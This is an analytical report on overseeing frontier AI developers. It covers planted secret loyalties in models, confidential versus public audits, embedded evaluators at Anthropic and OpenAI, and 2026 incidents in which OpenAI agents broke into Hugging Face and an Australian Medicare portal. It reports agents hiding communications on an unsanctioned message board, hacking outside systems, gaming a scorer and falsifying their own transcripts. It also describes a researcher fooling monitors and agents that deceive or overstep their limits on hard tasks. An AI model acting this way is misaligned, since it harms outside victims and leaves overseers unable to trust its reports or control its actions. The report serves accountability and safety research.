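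They want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. This is a sensible way to address the conflict of interest, and it applies equally to Pistillo and colleagues' proposal that companies report directly to the government, because reports that go only to people who work for the president give no protection against him.

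Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues propose that independent researchers test the commercial models that many officials use. They argue that a company could then resist pressure to plant a loyalty by saying that outsiders would detect it. But the evidence they cite suggests that outsiders could miss it. Researchers testing a commercial model usually have the same access as the team that failed in Anthropic's experiment, and they may never see versions built for the military. Such tests could still catch something as crude as Grok's instruction in May 2025.

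### Publishing methods does not distribute computing power

Publishing training methods may do less to limit the concentration of power than people worried about it hope, because others still need chips to use those methods. As Bostrom observed, when chips are scarce, openness about algorithms favours those who already have money and computing power.

Suppose one company owns 60% of the world's AI chips and two rivals own 20% each, and the first company's secret methods make each of its chips ten times as useful. It then has about 94% of the effective computing power (600 units out of 640). If it publishes the methods, its share falls to 60%. Its two rivals gain a lot and might be able to stop it from seizing power, but everyone else still has no computing power. If the three companies' leaders are friends, or all answer to the same president, the public has gained very little.

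This is a strong objection to publishing methods as a way to share power, but it hardly weakens the case for disclosure as a way to expose a plot. An auditor needs far fewer chips to examine a model than the developer used to train it, and can use the developer's machines. More people could also use a powerful model without having their own chips. A law could require a company to give courts, legislators and opposition parties access to the same systems as the government, running on the company's computers. But the company could cut off their access when they needed it most, or give them a worse model and say it was the same one.

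### Disclosed records can be false

Someone who can plant a hidden loyalty in a model can probably also falsify the training records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. For example, the developer could compute a digital fingerprint of each batch of training data and deposit it with an outside body during training. If anyone altered the data later, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

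That prevents people from rewriting the records afterwards, but not from lying at the time, because the company can deposit a valid fingerprint of data it never used. Inspectors could try to catch this by rerunning short stretches of training from saved copies of the weights and comparing the results. But if a conspirator falsified one of 100 stretches and inspectors reran ten at random, they would have a 10% chance of picking the false one. Rerunning all of them would take as much computation as training the model again.

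Having to falsify records still makes a plot harder. The conspirator has to keep them consistent with everything else the company has written down, and may need help from colleagues who could report him. Publishing the records, as the AI Futures Project has since proposed for nearly all frontier research, would give more people a chance to notice an inconsistency.

But the protection that colleagues provide is weakening. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase by November 2026. An agent that is secretly loyal to the person making a strange request will not call a journalist, as an engineer may. Disclosure rules would therefore work better if companies adopted them while people still did enough of the work to notice false records.

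### Other would-be autocrats

Publishing methods to help prevent a coup in one country could also help a dictator in another. To stay in power, he needs better AI than his opponents have, but not the best in the world. With enough chips and a published method, he could train police and surveillance systems that obey only him.

Keeping training methods secret gives a foreign autocrat's subjects limited protection, because he can already download open-weight models that are probably four to eight months behind the best closed ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train prototype secret loyalties into such models, and that these loyalties evade audits based on questioning. The extra harm from publication comes from whatever the newest methods add to these models, which could be a lot near transformative capability. Preventing a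 coup at home doesn't require giving him those methods, because a confidential audit would expose a secret loyalty without teaching anyone how to train the model.

Researchers who study secret loyalties have a similar problem. When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* said the work seemed very "dual use", meaning that it could help attackers as well as defenders, one of its authors agreed. The author suggested that researchers could build models with planted loyalties and publish what they learn from studying them, but not how they made them. Withholding the methods would make the experiments harder to repeat, but it would let auditors learn what to look for without giving conspirators instructions.

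### The case for a trusted leader

Some people would prefer one responsible developer to be far ahead of the others, so that it has time to make its systems safe. Kokotajlo once held this view. Such a lead would also leave fewer people in a position to seize power.

Whether a successful coup is more likely with one leading AI company or with several equally strong ones depends on whether rivals could stop one another, which nobody has tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the head of any leading company has a 5% chance of attempting a coup. The chance of an attempt is then 5% with one company and about 23% with five, though the other four could resist. If an unopposed attempt succeeds 90% of the time and an opposed one 15%, the chance of a successful coup is 4.5% with one company and about 3.7% with five. If an opposed attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the chance with five companies rises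 to about 7.3%, which makes a single leader safer. These figures leave out accidents, which are more likely in a close race.

Trust in one leader has other limits. He may resign or die, or a government may take over the company, including AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. He may also be wrong about his own models, because someone could tamper with them without his knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne list foreign states, insiders and misaligned AI agents among those who might.

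An honest leader has his own reasons to let auditors see the training data and weights. If the auditors work under a confidentiality agreement, he should lose little of his lead. A leader who refuses is asking the public to trust everyone who can alter his models, including people he may not know about.

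## Outside investigators inside AI companies: METR's risk report and OpenAI's embedded assessors

In 2026 several AI companies began letting outside investigators read private records, interview staff and test models that the public could not use. The investigators agreed to keep the companies' secrets and publish their own conclusions. In principle, this lets the public benefit from scrutiny without revealing the companies' methods to rivals, but how well it works depends largely on what the investigators can see and how much of it they can disclose.

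### The Frontier Risk Report

The non-profit METR tried this with four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. An agent is a model that works through tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, and whether the company could then shut it down.

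METR divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored their agents and how fast their models were improving.

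METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public version. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. By contrast, METR (2026) noted in June that its evaluation of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff.

METR was assessing companies rather than particular models, so it did not have to wait for a release and could examine the internal use that worried Kokotajlo. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

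### What METR found

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises evidence that the agents could already complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, agents rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent. METR based these conclusions on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents.

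When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish it or to appear to have finished it. METR drew on published reports, incidents companies had disclosed to it privately, and cheating on its own tests. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The companies' safeguards varied in quality. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read his notes, and METR concluded that they would have caught him almost immediately if they could. A real model would have had more trouble hiding its reasoning than he did, because the best models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

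METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

Publishing this probably helped rivals very little, since a competitor cannot train a better model by learning that another company's agents cheat on hard tasks. But METR needed to know something about training methods to reach its conclusions, because how far monitors can rely on a model's chain of thought depends on its architecture and training. The companies told METR that they did not use architectures that let models think in something other than human language, and that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also tested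 the models on four benchmarks without reasoning. As with DeepSeek's R1, a few sentences about training were very useful for judging safety but would have been little help to anyone building a model.

### Redactions and silent exits

METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had withheld no information important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because it comes from people who had seen what was withheld. However, METR alone decided what counted as important, and it admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a warning to readers.

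Any company could also have left the exercise before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. The companies most worth reading about may be the most likely to leave. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public would have seen the same report on the other four.

METR acknowledges that it accepted this because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. That dependence affected both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

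Money is less of a problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to their models, which it also relies on for research. If METR annoys a company, it may lose the ability to investigate at all, rather than just a fee, as an accounting firm might.

### What secrecy about methods cost the investigators

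Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped run the exercise, later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to plan its argument about risk before it saw the evidence, because every question needed a link to misalignment that was obvious to the company. METR could ask about dangers it already had in mind, such as models that think in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail", although the answer might have suggested better questions.

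A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Even honest owners may not know about every unlocked door. Several AI companies have reported that they accidentally trained on their models' chains of thought. A company that had done this without noticing could truthfully tell METR that it had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but someone reading the training code might find the mistake.

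Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterward, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the information, because the companies had not yet decided what to redact. For three weeks, the researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors hid from his own manager how the work was going. When the group could talk to more people, Cotra says, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up.

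Confidentiality therefore limited what METR could publish and also made its investigation worse. Cotra would ideally like nearly all frontier research to be public, but companies could fix much of this problem without going that far. They could answer open-ended questions about training under a confidentiality agreement and let more of METR's staff read the answers. Neither change would reveal a method to competitors unless somebody leaked it.

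### Cotra's argument for evidence transparency

By September 2026, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that this was premature because the claims were too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody had a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it is aligned, or because training taught it to do well on that kind of test.

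She thought outside investigators should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for ways to test them. She also thought they should aim for what she calls evidence transparency, publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could decide for themselves what the evidence meant.

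Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from one another's safety work. Their researchers already read rivals' published reports, but these seldom contain enough practical detail to copy what works. Sharing it privately is difficult for legal and social reasons.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
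- Other people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator has to show its evidence and methods, a company will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly or incompetent one.

The benefit to other companies is the hardest to reconcile with worries about methods spreading. A report that lets a competitor reproduce a safety technique has disclosed a method. Sharing a monitoring system is mostly harmless, but sharing alignment training is riskier, because the reinforcement learning that makes a model follow instructions may also make it more capable.

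The other two benefits require less, because an outside scientist can learn a lot from incident records and test results, and can judge an evaluator by how it analysed them, without being able to train a model. Cotra accepts that investigators will never publish everything. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

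### The case for confidential audit

Companies answer that a trusted investigator can examine their secrets without publishing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, including details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company would therefore give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk.

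Confidential reviews can produce public criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected in part that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to be much evidence about the overall risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review but had removed nothing from it.

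A further disagreement followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The review let the public know that a well-informed outsider doubted Anthropic's judgement, while giving rivals almost no information about how to build the models.

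Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison works well for confidentiality, since bank examiners don't publish a bank's customer records. It is less convincing on independence, because Anthropic invited METR in, while a bank cannot pick its examiners or refuse to have them.

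### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The hardest test of confidential auditing so far was METR's assessment of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. If AI research accelerates sharply, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone is ready for them. METR worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

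METR's access was much deeper than in the spring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, and figures on computing power and on spending by agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

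METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI doing research work had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that the acceleration was not due to Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

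Staff gave a higher figure. Those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures could be right, since individual productivity is different from the company's overall progress, but METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. Someone who knew only the staff's estimate could have badly misjudged the pace of progress.

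METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the redacted report did not achieve evidence transparency and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

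Redactions mattered much less in the Frontier Risk Report because evidence that agents cheat, or that a monitor has gaps, does not show how to build a better model. Evidence about why research has accelerated may do so, since it could show a rival which techniques and uses of AI save the most time. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to withhold some of it. But this also means that a confidential audit gives outsiders the least evidence for checking the auditor on one of the most important questions about transformative AI.

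There was particular reason to check METR's judgement this time, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence as a whole. A second team could read the full report under the same confidentiality agreement and say whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would test METR's judgement without sending the evidence to competitors, but would not help other companies learn from Anthropic's safety work.

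### The promises of September 2026

METR's work at Anthropic began in August, before the best-known promises of access. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators inside, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

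Anthropic acted first, announcing later in September that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would become an embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's" and its admission that exact details were "still being worked out".

The arrangement with METR was more definite. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand only narrowly defined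 redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

These terms are better than those of the 11-week assessment, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. They followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

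METR's team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Access to the architecture could matter for safety because METR's confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring rested partly on the claim that the best models could not do long reasoning without writing it down, a limit that depends on their architecture. If Anthropic adopted a new design that weakened this limit, METR might have to rely on the company to disclose the change.

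Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and so far only METR has reached the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that public reporting by independent assessors could give people "a clearer view" of how labs manage risk. OpenAI also said that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

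Apollo has the most clearly described task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test whether models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will examine:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
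3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

To examine the first claim, Apollo will see relevant training data, saved copies of models from different stages of training, and records of how OpenAI intervened in the process. METR could not ask openly for this kind of information in the spring. Apollo can say whether a training method encouraged deception without publishing the method, so a confidential audit suits the question well.

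METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

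Apollo's publishing terms are unusually detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish information learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to that information or Apollo can establish it independently.

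Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a reward accidentally encouraged a model to conceal its mistakes. If the training records confirm this, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If nobody wrote it down and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. This rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep true statements out of the report when only its own staff could confirm them.

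The terms for METR and Apollo have varied considerably:

| Assessment | Staff or length | What the company can keep out of print | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies over a four-week window | Any non-public information about itself | That important evidence is missing, but not that a company withdrew |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depend on them |
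| METR at Anthropic under the October terms | Six people | Narrowly defined categories | Why it disagrees with a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and employees' statements it will not attest to | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

### Is this employee-like access?

Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

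That last rule could discourage the employees an assessor most needs to hear from. Those with serious concerns may not want the company to know they raised them, and OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

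Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI can also refuse to give Apollo information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that investigators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

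OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI's protocols also provide for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The disclosure rules may matter for Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He is glad the programme exists but agrees that it falls short of what Altman promised.

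The critics are right about the promise. An employee can follow up an odd remark from a colleague or notice an argument in a channel he had no reason to read. An assessor with a fixed task and a list of approved contacts can investigate known worries in depth but may miss those nobody has listed, which was also the weakness of METR's questionnaire. Still, OpenAI has a reasonable argument for starting with narrow tasks. Nobody knows how to run these assessments well yet, and a small team may learn more from studying one training run than from a quick look at everything.

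Even with full access, a small team would have far too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell says of the METR team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that they have to keep up with internal documents while designing their own tests. If each of METR's six researchers read as many flagged transcripts a week as Anthropic's whole staff does now, people would still read only about one in 300.

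More staff would help, but the companies would still decide who does the work and whether it continues. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics see the same conflicts of interest as in accounting and think only state regulation would be enough. A government could require large developers to admit assessors, let a public body choose them, and forbid developers from ending an investigation because they dislike the findings. These rules would not require developers to publish their training methods.

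## Incidents with unreleased models in 2026 and what governments were told

Embedded assessors work only at companies that admit them. When a model does harm somewhere else, the people affected usually depend on its developer to tell them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An unreleased model led the first break-in and carried out the second. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in the day after it realised its agents were involved, but took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare one.

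### The attack on Hugging Face

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test of hacking ability, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
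| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the break-in ended. The company told users what kinds of data the intruder had reached, advised them to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked or an unrestricted open-weight model. It did not mention that an AI company might have lost control of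 its own test.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true but incomplete. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's August technical report gives a similar order of events. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

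The public also learned only in August about the alerts in June and early July, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise at the time that the agents had built a message board, or why that mattered. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A reader of the July announcement would have thought the company had caught a sudden, unforeseeable failure.

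### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days they had planned.

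The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the extra visits, they had about 1,300, all with the agents' raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of one of the leading agents.

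Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the models were after the test's solutions. The agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them, and had managed this on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts.

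That is more worrying than looking up answers, because developers rely on transcripts to find out what their agents have done. OpenAI might have disclosed this finding without outsiders on site, but the outsiders gave the public a reason to believe the account.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which the investigators listed themselves:

- Their agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, how the behaviour had arisen, how well OpenAI had responded and whether its planned repairs would work.
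- They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. The private version had more than 100.

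The investigators said that OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions without a note to readers. They also admitted that, in some drafting and redaction decisions, they considered the risk that other companies would stop inviting investigators in.

Of the two August reports, OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91 (Fortune, 2026). The public learned far more from them about this attack than it usually learns about a break-in at a private company. But the only published evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June comes from OpenAI.

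### The Medicare portal

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into non-public parts of the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
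| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

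Much of this chronology comes from those documents, which a senator requested and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises. The harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor" in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (Information Age).

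OpenAI's delay in giving notice caused more anger than the damage. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At the parliamentary inquiry, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, was asked why nobody had called a minister. He said that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to tell their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that this was a mistake. He said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and that it had recently told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

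The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email because staff checked the inbox once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prompt reporting by a company does little to inform the government if nobody is monitoring the inbox.

OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, although some employees said they had known for weeks.

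OpenAI then promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, and published them on 16 September with six examples. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among the examples. Under the rules, incidents that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible" rather than by a fixed deadline. OpenAI has a good reason to let a victim repair a flaw before describing it in public, but the public may then hear last about the incidents that matter most to it.

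### What earlier notice could have changed

A warning would have had to reach Hugging Face before 11 July to be of help. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in its hacking test had taken control of one of its internal systems. It sensibly reported the software flaw behind this to the vendor the next day. It had no obvious reason to warn Hugging Face, because it didn't know where the agents would go next.

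There had been a clue in May, however, when agents in other training runs used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the July agents also relied on exposed credentials. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face in May, Hugging Face might have looked for other exposed credentials and cancelled them. It's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the credentials then, and so whether the company could have given a warning.

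A legal duty to report might still have helped, because somebody would have had to decide whether each alert was serious enough to report. On 27 June that decision fell to the staff on call. If the law had required a senior manager to sign a report, or to record why none was necessary, people with the authority to stop the test might have learned of the message board.

Earlier notice to Australia would have had a more certain benefit. For 29 days after OpenAI documented the breach, Services Australia didn't know its portal had a flaw. It confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI emailed, so an email on 12 August could have led to confirmation by 17 August instead of 15 September. Nobody has reported that another intruder used the flaw in the meantime.

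Publicity about the first incident also helped to uncover the second. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review begun after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts for the same reason and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no such cases there. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging Face attack. Nobody in Australia knew then that the Medicare portal had been breached five weeks earlier. If OpenAI had admitted its role only to Hugging Face, its competitors and foreign governments would have had less reason to check their own systems.

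Only OpenAI could have carried out its review. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review used about 7,000 chips to process 50 petabytes of records and cost more than $500,000 a day. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. Kwon agreed at the hearing that without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have discovered the breach. Breach-notification laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it can't report a break-in that only the developer of the responsible agent knows about.

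None of these warnings required OpenAI to reveal its training methods. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it and which credentials they held, and Services Australia needed to know where the flaw was. Preventing another attack, however, requires finding out why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI did disclose that it had trained the main model during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so the model may have learned to use both because doing so earned rewards. An outside investigator could test that explanation by reading the records of those training runs in confidence, but the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the subject.

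### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models they never release. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use and the possibility that a model will evade oversight. Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

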